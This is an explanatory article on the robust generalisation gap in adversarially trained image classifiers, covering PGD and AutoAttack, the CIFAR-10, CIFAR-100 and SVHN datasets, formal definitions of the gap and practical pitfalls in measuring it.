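# The robust generalisation gap: how it is defined and measured on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

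## Adversarial training and the three image datasets

The robust generalisation gap measures how much better an image classifier withstands small, deliberate alterations to its training images than to new ones. An image classifier, here always a neural network, takes the colour values of a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Developers train the network on labelled images by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine the scores, and then check it on a separate test set. Most classifiers do somewhat worse on the test set than on the training images. In networks trained to resist deliberate alterations, that resistance usually drops much more between training and test images.

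### Adversarial examples and the perturbation radius

A network can classify nearly every test image correctly and still fail on slightly altered versions of them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of unseen digits correctly. A simple one-step attack on the same digits reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

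To state this exactly, let x be an image, y its correct label and f(x)_c the score that the network f gives to class c. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, one small number for each colour value in the image. The attack succeeds if

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{with}\quad \delta\in\Delta=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon\}.$$

The altered image x + δ is then an adversarial example. The set Δ is a norm ball, which contains every perturbation whose size under a chosen norm is at most the perturbation radius ε. Most work on the gap uses the maximum norm, L∞, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single colour value. The main alternative is the L2 norm, the Euclidean length of the list of changes.

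The usual radius is 8/255 in the L∞ norm, a fraction that comes from how computers store images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes each 32-by-32 colour image in the CIFAR files as 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 values each for red, green and blue. A byte runs from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 units becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. A red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. All 3,072 values can change by up to 8 units at once, each in its own direction, provided the result is still a valid image. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8 units has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 radius of 0.5 that is common on the same images.

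The radius must be small enough that an image's true label does not change. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier could withstand. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use a radius of 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets in *RobustBench*, a standardised benchmark from 2021, because the true label should hold everywhere inside the ball. They also concede that resistance to such perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since an image can change in other ways that preserve its label, such as a small rotation or colour shift.

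Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in Δ. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of useful size, and the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so the resulting figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy and means little unless the attack is named.

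### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average over the training images. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class; the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. Adversarial training puts the worst perturbed version of each image in place of the image itself. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the problem as

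$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

where the sum runs over the training images. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network: find the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training: find weights for which even that loss is small.

Mądry and colleagues set out the goal a little differently. In place of the sum over training images they have an expectation over the distribution that the images come from:

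$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training is attractive because if the inner loss is small enough for an image, no allowed attack can fool the network on that image. But a developer has only a finite sample from the distribution 𝒟, so training reduces the sum of losses over that sample, while users care about the expected loss over 𝒟. The robust generalisation gap measures how much performance on the sample can differ from performance on 𝒟, using accuracy instead of loss.

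### One training step

The inner maximisation can't be solved exactly in practice, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For their CIFAR-10 networks, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 units each, within a radius of 8 units on the 0–255 pixel scale. Each update of the weights then handles every image in a batch as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the ball, so that every colour value shifts by a random amount between −8 and +8.
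2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives, for each colour value, the direction in which the loss rises. Keep only the sign and move each value by 2 units in that direction.
3. Project back onto the ball. Under the L∞ norm this is just clipping: any value more than 8 units from the original goes back to the nearest limit. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until seven steps are complete.
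4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the perturbed image, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.

In symbols, with α for the step size and Π for the projection, each pass through steps 2 and 3 is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t),y)\big).$$

If the random start moves the red value from 100 to 103 and the gradient stays positive, the next steps take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, where it stays. If it starts at 92 instead, it reaches only 106 after seven steps. The attack uses the gradient's sign because, when the limit applies to each value separately, moving every value by the full step raises a locally linear loss fastest, however small the gradient for that value.

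Step 4 might not make progress on the min-max problem, because changing the weights may also change the worst perturbation. To justify the step, Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, which says that the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid descent direction for the outer problem. They admit that the theorem's conditions don't hold here, because these networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They rely instead on their experiments, in which the adversarial loss on the training images fell steadily.

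With seven attack steps, each weight update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes a single step of length ε. However, Mądry and colleagues found that, at large radii, networks trained on FGSM examples overfit to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and had no resistance to PGD. When they trained small networks against PGD, some ended up assigning every image to the same class, although they could learn a useful classifier from unaltered images. For CIFAR-10 they therefore also trained a version of their network with layers ten times as wide.

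### PGD-10 and AutoAttack

Testing uses the same loop without the weight update. PGD-k is the attack with k gradient steps. PGD needs little enough computation to run repeatedly during training, but the measured accuracy depends on its settings. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

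Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients would not do much better than PGD. They had restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that this conjecture can fail. One weakness of PGD is its fixed step size, which strongly affects the result, and no single setting suits all networks. Another is the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to step in. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which changes no prediction and makes the network no more robust.

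AutoAttack is their remedy, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and, at set points in the run, halves them if too few recent steps have raised the loss or if the best loss so far has stalled. After each halving it resumes from the best point found.
- Targeted APGD-DLR, the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This loss divides the lead of the correct class over a rival by a difference between other high scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect on it. The attack aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
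- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction and also tries nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search of 5,000 queries that looks only at the network's scores and uses no gradients.

The three gradient-based attacks run for 100 iterations each. Each attack runs only on the images that all earlier attacks failed on, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Nine target classes cover every wrong class in a ten-class dataset, but CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes for each image.

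Using AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, compared with a previously reported 47.04%. PGD had been reasonably accurate for that model but was very inaccurate for other defences. Across 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 79.67% of test images under APGD-CE alone and 40.22% under the full ensemble. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the default benchmark for defences.

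### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

Three datasets of 32-by-32 colour images supply most of the measurements of the gap.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Training images per class | Test images per class | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | Animals and vehicles |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | Animals, plants, people, objects, scenes |
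| SVHN | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 | roughly 4,500 to 14,000 | roughly 1,600 to 5,000 | House-number digits |

Both CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of the 80 million tiny images dataset. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. They do not overlap, and Krizhevsky notes that pickup trucks are in neither "automobile" nor "truck". CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples. Its classes are also more similar to each other. They form 20 superclasses of five, and a network has to tell a leopard from a lion and a tiger, or a maple from an oak.

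*Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced SVHN (Street View House Numbers) as a harder and more realistic successor to the standard dataset of handwritten digits. A detector picked out house-number signs in Google Street View photographs from several countries, and paid workers screened the detections and transcribed the digits. The dataset has 73,257 digits for training and 26,032 for testing, and Netzer and colleagues put human accuracy on the test digits at 98.0%. The digits vary widely in font, colour and lighting, and some of the originals were only 9 pixels high. Neighbouring digits often remain visible in the crop, but the label refers to the digit in the centre (*Fast convolutional neural networks on FPGAs with hls4ml*, 2021).

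SVHN also has an extra set of 531,131 digits, over seven times the size of the regular training set. To gather it, Netzer and colleagues made the detector stricter, which favoured clearer signs, so the extra digits are somewhat easier than those in the regular training and test sets.

The SVHN classes are also uneven. According to the class shares in *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020), the most common digit makes up about 20% of the test set and the rarest about 6%. This imbalance raises the baseline for robust accuracy. A network that predicts the same class for every image is immune to all perturbations. It would score about 20% on SVHN by always predicting the most common digit, but only 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

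### Robust on the training images, much less so on new ones

Adversarial training reduces the loss under attack on the training images, and Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks fit the adversarial examples increasingly well. The trained networks still make many errors on new images under attack. Rice and colleagues trained networks at a radius of 8/255, and the lowest test error each reached under a PGD attack was 39.0% on SVHN, 43.2% on CIFAR-10 and 71.9% on CIFAR-100. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best point in each run, chosen using the test images themselves. After that point, the loss under attack kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images, a pattern that Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting.

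Researchers reported a large gap on CIFAR-10 in 2018. An adversarially trained network can classify almost all its training images correctly, even under attack, and still misclassify a large share of new images under the same attack.

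## How the robust generalisation gap is defined

The formal definition compares a network's errors on its training images with its errors on the whole distribution that those images come from. Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), begin with the robust error, the share of images for which at least one allowed perturbation makes the network wrong. On the distribution 𝒟 this is

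$$E(w;\epsilon,\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x',w)\neq y\big)\Big],$$

where w stands for the network's weights. The indicator **1**(·) equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. On the training sample S, the expectation becomes an average over the training images. The robust generalisation gap is the difference:

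$$g(w)=E(w;\epsilon,\mathcal{D})-E(w;\epsilon,S).$$

Experimenters can't compute this directly, because they have neither the whole distribution nor the exact worst case for each image. Luo and colleagues therefore define the gap for a named attack A:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_A=\mathrm{RobAcc}^A_{\text{train}}-\mathrm{RobAcc}^A_{\text{test}}.$$

A network that correctly classifies 90% of its training images and 50% of the test images under PGD-10 has a PGD-10 gap of 40 percentage points.

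### From the formal definition to a measured number

The two definitions subtract in opposite orders because the first counts errors and the second counts correct answers. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, so g(w) also equals exact robust accuracy on the training sample minus exact robust accuracy on the distribution. Two substitutions then turn it into the working definition: a test set stands in for the distribution, and an attack stands in for the exact maximum. (The notation can mislead here. Luo and colleagues write 𝒟 for the training set, while Kim and colleagues use it for the distribution and, in an appendix, for the test set.)

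The test term of the gap has sampling error. A proportion p measured on n independent images has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For a robust accuracy near 50% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error is half a percentage point, which gives a 95% interval of about one point either way. With only 1,000 test images, the interval widens to about three points either way. The training term has no sampling error if the attack runs on every training image, because S is the training set itself. The calculation also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network. If someone did, as with the best checkpoints of Rice and colleagues, test accuracy is slightly overestimated and the gap slightly underestimated.

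Using an attack has a less obvious cost. Let m_train be the share of training images that have an adversarial example which the attack fails to find, and m_test the same share for test images. Each failure makes an image look robust when it is not, so, leaving sampling error aside,

$$\mathrm{Gap}_A=g+(m_{\text{train}}-m_{\text{test}}).$$

The measured gap is the difference between an upper bound on robust training accuracy and an upper bound on robust test accuracy, so it can be too large or too small. If the exact accuracies are 60% on training images and 45% on test images, the exact gap is 15 points. A weak attack that yields accuracies of 70% and 48% would give a measured gap of 22 points, while one that yields 62% and 50% would give 12. A stronger attack brings both accuracies closer to their exact values, but the measured gap may grow or shrink as they change.

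The choice of attack seems to matter little for most networks. Kim and colleagues computed the gap with both PGD-10 and AutoAttack for 30 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and the two sets of gaps lay almost on a straight line, with two exceptions. This supports using PGD-10 to rank most networks by their gap, but the two attacks may still give different values for the same network, since the line can have any slope.

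### What a change in the gap can mean

Write G for the gap and A for robust accuracy. For two networks under the same attack, or one network at two points in training, subtracting one gap from the other gives

$$G_2-G_1=(A_{\text{train},2}-A_{\text{train},1})-(A_{\text{test},2}-A_{\text{test},1}),$$

or, more briefly, ΔG = ΔA_train − ΔA_test. The gap shrinks when test accuracy rises, but it also shrinks when training accuracy falls. The change in the gap alone can't tell these apart.

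Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), published both accuracies for many variants of adversarial training, which makes the split visible. They trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 and ran AutoAttack at the end of training. Converted from errors to accuracies, six of their results are:

| Variant | Training robust accuracy (%) | Test robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
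|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.3 | 37.2 | 52.1 |
| Label smoothing | 92.0 | 38.8 | 53.2 |
| Label noise | 70.0 | 43.8 | 26.2 |
| Cyclic learning rate | 64.6 | 46.4 | 18.2 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9 | 41.4 | 12.5 |
| AutoAugment | 52.1 | 46.0 | 6.1 |

AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of transformations to the training images, narrowed the gap by 46.0 points relative to the baseline. About four fifths of the narrowing came from a worse fit to the training images, as training accuracy fell by 37.2 points. The rest came from an 8.8-point rise in test accuracy, which is the only part that benefits users.

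The gap can also shrink while test robustness gets worse. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that favours regions where the loss changes little with the weights, has a gap 5.7 points smaller than the cyclic schedule, which repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. Its test accuracy is 5.0 points lower, and its training accuracy is 10.7 points lower. (Stutz and colleagues evaluated on 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two between rows could easily be chance.)

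A constant classifier is the extreme case. A network that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image is right on 10% of both the training and test images under any attack, so its gap is zero at chance accuracy. On SVHN, the gap would be the difference between the chosen digit's shares of the training and test sets, which need not be exactly zero and could be negative. Some of the small networks trained by Mądry and colleagues ended up as constant classifiers.

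A network with no robustness can also have a gap of zero. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) trained a network in the ordinary way, and it classified 92.9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under a seven-step PGD attack, its accuracy was 0.0% on both the training and test images.

The gap can't exceed robust training accuracy, because robust test accuracy can't fall below zero. A network that hasn't learned to resist the attack on its training images therefore can't have a large gap. Some of the networks that Kim and colleagues trained reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so their gap equals their test error under attack.

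### The gap in accuracy and the gap in loss

Adversarial training minimises a loss, and much of the theory concerns losses, so some researchers measure the gap as mean adversarial loss on test images minus mean adversarial loss on training images. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this equals the gap in accuracy. Cross-entropy depends on the probability given to the correct class, so the gap in cross-entropy can change while the gap in accuracy stays the same.

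Take four test images from a two-class problem, where a prediction is correct if the correct class gets a probability above 0.5. At two points in training, the network gives the correct class these probabilities under attack:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.71 |
| Later | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 75% | 1.33 |

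Suppose training accuracy stays at 100% and training loss at 0.10. The gap in accuracy then falls from 50 points to 25, while the gap in loss doubles from 0.61 to 1.23. The two gaps move in opposite directions because of image 4. The network misclassifies it both before and after, so its contribution to accuracy doesn't change, but the network becomes far more confident in the wrong answer and the loss on that image rises from 0.92 to 4.61.

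Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. Late in training, the baseline's adversarial loss on test images reached about 4. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of only 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, although its accuracy would be at chance. Most of the excess came from images misclassified with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues point out that above about 2.3, a lower loss mostly means less confidence in wrong answers and does little for accuracy, whereas below that level a lower loss went with fewer errors.

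Label smoothing is their clearest case. It replaces the training target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower figure and spreads the rest over the other classes. It reduced the adversarial loss on test images, but training accuracy rose by 2.7 points and test accuracy by only 1.6, so the accuracy gap widened by 1.1 points. Label noise randomly replaces some training labels, which gives the same target on average. It also reduced the loss, but it halved the accuracy gap relative to the baseline. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness may explain the difference.

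The gap in loss has two further drawbacks as a measure of robustness. Rescaling a network's scores changes the loss but no prediction, so two networks with the same exact robust accuracy can have different gaps in loss. AutoAttack also can't estimate the gap in loss, because it stops attacking an image once it finds an adversarial example and does not maximise the cross-entropy. Stutz and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack for accuracy and a 20-step PGD attack with ten random restarts for loss.

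Theoretical papers sometimes use a version between the two. *S2O* (2026) counts a training image as an error unless the correct class outscores every other class by more than a margin γ, but it requires no margin for new images. The margin can only add training errors, so this gap is never larger than the gap in accuracy.

### The robust gap and the standard gap

The standard gap is the same subtraction on unperturbed images. Wang and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 with wide residual networks, a larger relative of ResNet-18. They trained one network in the ordinary way, two on images with random noise and one on seven-step PGD examples. They then measured each network's accuracy on unaltered images, under random noise of two sizes, and under PGD-7. Random noise gives a "statistical" measure of robustness, which depends on how often a random perturbation causes an error and not on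 whether any perturbation could. Subtracting their test accuracies from their training accuracies, all averages over five runs, gives these gaps in percentage points:

| Accuracy measured on | Ordinary training | Noise training, 0.157 | Noise training, 0.5 | PGD training, 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Random noise, 0.157 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Random noise, 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
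| PGD-7, 0.157 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 27.2 |

Wang and colleagues contrast a gap of 27.2 points for adversarial accuracy with gaps of up to about 8 points for the natural and statistical measures. Only the PGD-trained network has the 27.2-point gap; it classified 67.3% of training images and 40.1% of test images correctly under attack. The other three networks have almost no adversarial gap because they classify almost no images correctly under attack. The PGD-trained network also has the largest natural and statistical gaps, at 8.2 to 8.8 points, while those of the other networks are at most 6.0. The fair comparison is therefore within the last column, where the PGD-trained network's robust gap is more than three times its standard gap of 8.2 points.

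Wang and colleagues describe the radius in this experiment, 0.157, as roughly 8/255, but on a scale from 0 to 1, 8/255 is 0.031. The figures would agree if the images had first been divided by about 0.2, which is close to the usual rescaling for CIFAR-10. The test accuracy of 40.1% also looks plausible for a radius of 8/255 and much too high for one five times as large.

The robust gap on CIFAR-10 varies between adversarially trained models. Wang and colleagues report a gap of 27.2 points, with adversarial accuracy of 67.3% on the training set and 40.1% on the test set. They also cite a 2018 result with a gap of 50 points, from 97% on the training set and 47% on the test set. Both accuracies are higher in the 2018 result, but the gap is wider because training accuracy is higher by much more.

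They also offer a theoretical reason to expect a larger gap under attack, based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For unaltered images and random noise, their upper bound on the gap in loss grows with the logarithm of the width of the network's widest layer. For worst-case perturbations, the complexity has a lower bound that grows with the square root of the number of input values (about 55 for a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values). They acknowledge that this lower bound on complexity doesn't directly bound the gap, so the argument makes a large robust gap unsurprising but doesn't prove that one must occur.

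### Other quantities with similar names

Several other comparisons go by "generalisation" or "gap" in the same literature. They differ in which networks, images and attacks they compare.

| Quantity | Networks | Images | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust generalisation gap | One | Training and test | The same on both |
| Loss of robustness against unseen attacks | One | Test only | The training attack and others |
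| Cross generalisation gap | A robust one and a standard one | Test only | None |
| Best-to-final drop | One, at two checkpoints | Test only | The same at both |

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) use "adversarially robust generalization" both for the difference between training and test data and for robustness to kinds of attack not used in training. Their experiments mainly concern the second. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against L∞ perturbations and tested them under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. Their summary measure, worst-case accuracy, is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack in the set.

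A ResNet classified 54.18% of test images correctly under the L∞ PGD attack but 15.90% under the L1 version, and its worst-case accuracy was 14.32%. PVTv2, a network built on attention layers, had a lower accuracy than the ResNet under the L∞ attack, at 46.48%, but a higher worst-case accuracy, at 33.54%. The ResNet's 38-point drop between the L∞ and L1 attacks is about the size of many robust generalisation gaps, but it compares two accuracies on test images and doesn't measure how the network performs on its training set.

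*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) defines the "cross generalization gap" as the expected loss of an adversarially trained model on unperturbed test data minus that of a standard model, averaged over possible training sets. This is the gap the title refers to, not the difference between training and test robustness. The paper's theorems about it are for simple models such as a mixture of two Gaussians.

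*VanillaBench* (2026) measures a similar loss of accuracy and calls it the "accuracy gap". For CIFAR-10 at the L∞ radius, it reports that robust models are 12.01 points less accurate than the best standard model and 7.59 points less accurate than standard models of matching architecture. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses "generalization gap" for another quantity, the difference between standard and robust error in a theoretical model, although one of its footnotes also describes the gap in robust accuracy between training and test data.

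The best-to-final drop is the quantity most easily confused with the robust generalisation gap, because both often grow during the same training run. *Does Order Matter* (2026) distinguishes the two underlying problems, poor robust generalisation and robust overfitting. Poor robust generalisation means that error under attack is low on training data and high on test data, which a single checkpoint can show. Robust overfitting is a change during training, so detecting it requires at least two checkpoints.

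The identity for changes in the gap links the two quantities. Between the best and the final checkpoint, the change in test accuracy is minus the drop, so

$$G_{\text{final}}-G_{\text{best}}=(A_{\text{train,final}}-A_{\text{train,best}})+\text{drop}.$$

The gap therefore widens by the size of the drop plus any further rise in training accuracy. It can widen without a drop if training accuracy rises while test accuracy stays level. A network can also finish training with a sizeable gap and no robust overfitting. With the cyclic learning rate, Stutz and colleagues measured a gap of 18.2 points and a drop of 0.0.

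## How the gap is measured

Measuring a robust generalisation gap requires one trained network, one attack and two sets of images. Kim and colleagues measured the gap for 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks using PGD-10. The result depends on several choices that are easy to leave out of a paper. Some of these choices change the measured gap by more than the difference between two competing training methods.

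### The procedure

To get a number that others can reproduce, an experimenter can proceed as follows.

1. Pick a checkpoint, freeze its weights and put the network in evaluation mode, so that its answer for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.
2. Load the training and test images without random crops, flips or any other augmentation.
3. Run the same attack on every image in both sets, with the same radius, step size, number of steps and number of random restarts.
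4. Count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly both unaltered and after the attack. The unaltered image lies inside the ball too, so a mistake on it is already a failure.
5. Divide each count by the number of images in its set, and subtract the test figure from the training figure.

Measuring the gap with PGD-10 takes little compute compared with training. On CIFAR-10, the attack needs ten gradient computations for each of 60,000 images, or 600,000 in all. One epoch of adversarial training against PGD-10 (one pass through the 50,000 training images) needs eleven per image, or 550,000. Measuring the gap once therefore adds about 1% to the compute for a 100-epoch run like those of Luo and colleagues.

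### Why papers use PGD-10 for the gap

Luo and colleagues report AutoAttack accuracy as their headline result but measure the gap with PGD-10, which they describe as a standard and computationally stable choice for comparing training with test data. Kim and colleagues also chose PGD-10, because adversarial training methods commonly use PGD and some of the other quantities in their study require PGD examples. Their main obstacle to using AutoAttack was computing time, since it took ten minutes per batch on one of their larger networks, and they estimated that all their networks would take at least a year on six GPUs.

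Most of that computation goes on the training images. Only images that the network still classifies correctly under attack go through the whole ensemble, which takes 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further queries per image, compared with ten steps for PGD-10. If a network withstands the attacks on 45,000 of its 50,000 training images and on 5,000 of the 10,000 test images, attacking both sets would take roughly ten times as much computation as attacking the test set alone.

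The choice of attack matters a good deal for the accuracies themselves. Luo and colleagues propose HICAT, a form of adversarial training meant to stop a network from relying on misleading backgrounds, and compare it with their earlier method, DHAT. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, they report these test accuracies:

| Attack on the test images | DHAT (%) | HICAT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 60.49 | 61.87 |
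| PGD-20 | 59.95 | 61.42 |
| PGD-50 | 59.87 | 61.11 |
| C&W | 55.27 | 56.59 |
| AutoAttack | 53.10 | 54.56 |

Increasing PGD from 10 to 50 steps lowers HICAT's accuracy by only 0.76 points. The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, which replaces the cross-entropy loss with one based on the correct class's lead over the other classes' scores, lowers it by 5.28 points, and AutoAttack lowers it by 7.31.

Under PGD-10, these two networks have gaps of 3.51 points (DHAT) and 2.86 points (HICAT). Adding the gaps to the accuracies in the first row of the table gives PGD-10 training accuracies of 64.00% and 64.73%. Adding HICAT's gap to its AutoAttack accuracy would give 57.42%, which isn't its training accuracy under either attack.

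HICAT's gap under AutoAttack depends on how much further AutoAttack would lower its training accuracy. A further drop of 6 points, to 58.73%, would widen the gap to 4.17 points, while a drop of 9 points, to 55.73%, would narrow it to 1.17 points. A stronger attack widens the gap if it lowers test accuracy more than training accuracy.

The gap could be smaller or larger under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. A larger share of training images than test images survives PGD-10, so if AutoAttack broke the same fraction of the surviving images in both sets, the gap would shrink by that fraction. For HICAT, it would fall from 2.86 points to 2.52. But a network that has fitted its training images closely may place them further from its decision boundary than the test images. AutoAttack would then break a larger fraction of the surviving test images, which would push the gap up.

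Kim and colleagues found a near-linear relation between PGD-10 and AutoAttack gaps, which suggests that the ranking usually holds. One of their two exceptions is a network trained to maximise its margins. Croce and colleagues found this network overconfident, whereas most robust networks in their collection were underconfident. Extreme confidence can weaken PGD, which may partly explain the exception, though Kim and colleagues do not settle the cause.

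Even the same kind of attack can give different results in different code. Rice and colleagues measured an error of 42.3% on one of their networks with the 20-step PGD attack used for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, and 43.2% with their own PGD implementation. This 0.9-point difference is larger than the 0.65-point difference between the gaps of DHAT and HICAT, so a comparison needs the same code for the training and test measurements and for both networks.

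AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a network whose robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but fell to 7.40% when they gave Square Attack 30 random restarts instead of one. They added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers the accuracy remaining after the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points. Anyone measuring a gap with AutoAttack should check for that warning on both the training and test images.

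### Logged training accuracy

Adversarial training already attacks a batch at every update, so the code can log the average training accuracy on these attacked batches for each epoch with little extra computation. Subtracting test accuracy from this average can give a different result from the gap of the frozen network.

One reason is that the weights change during the epoch. With batches of 128 images, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 updates, so the logged accuracy is an average over 391 slightly different networks. While accuracy is rising, this average is lower than the accuracy of the checkpoint saved at the end. Each image is also counted just before the network trains on it again, an epoch after the last time.

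Some developers test a network whose weights are a running average of the weights during training. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes this method, stochastic weight averaging, as one way to improve robust generalisation. After each update, the new average is typically 99.5% of the old average plus 0.5% of the current weights. The logged accuracy comes from the current weights, so it belongs to a different network from the one tested.

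Augmentation creates another mismatch because it changes the training images but not the test images. A common recipe pads each training image by 4 pixels on every side, takes a random 32-by-32 crop and flips it horizontally half the time. There are 81 possible crop positions, each with or without a flip, so the network sees the original image about once in 162 epochs. Logged training accuracy therefore comes from images that are usually harder than the originals, which tends to make the gap look too small.

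Stronger augmentation makes the mismatch worse. Rice and colleagues tried cutout, which masks a random square of the image. Their best setting was a square 14 pixels wide, which covers up to 19% of the image. They also tried mixup, which blends two images and their labels. A blended image has no single correct class, so the usual definition of accuracy doesn't apply to it.

Batch normalisation, a standard component of these networks, also behaves differently in training and testing. It rescales values inside the network using a mean and a variance. In training mode it computes these from the current batch, so the prediction for an image, and any attack on it, depends on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode it uses fixed averages stored during training. If an experimenter attacks the network in one mode and measures accuracy in the other, the perturbations are made for a slightly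 different network, and some may no longer work.

Finally, the training attack may differ from the test attack. Kim and colleagues trained some of their networks against a single-step attack but tested them all with PGD-10. TRADES trains on the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest from the one on the unaltered image, without using the correct label to find it. A weaker training attack raises the logged accuracy and makes the gap look too large, whereas changing weights and augmentation usually lower it and make the gap look too small. These errors may partly cancel, but nobody can tell from the log alone. A fresh PGD-10 attack takes about as much compute as one epoch, so there is little reason to rely on the log.

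### The best or the final checkpoint

Because of robust overfitting, the best and final checkpoints of one run can have very different gaps. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues measured a test error under PGD of 43.2% at the best checkpoint and 51.4% at the final one, a difference of 8.2 points. The training error usually changes too. Both terms must come from the same checkpoint, because subtracting the best test accuracy from the final training accuracy gives a gap that no network in the run had.

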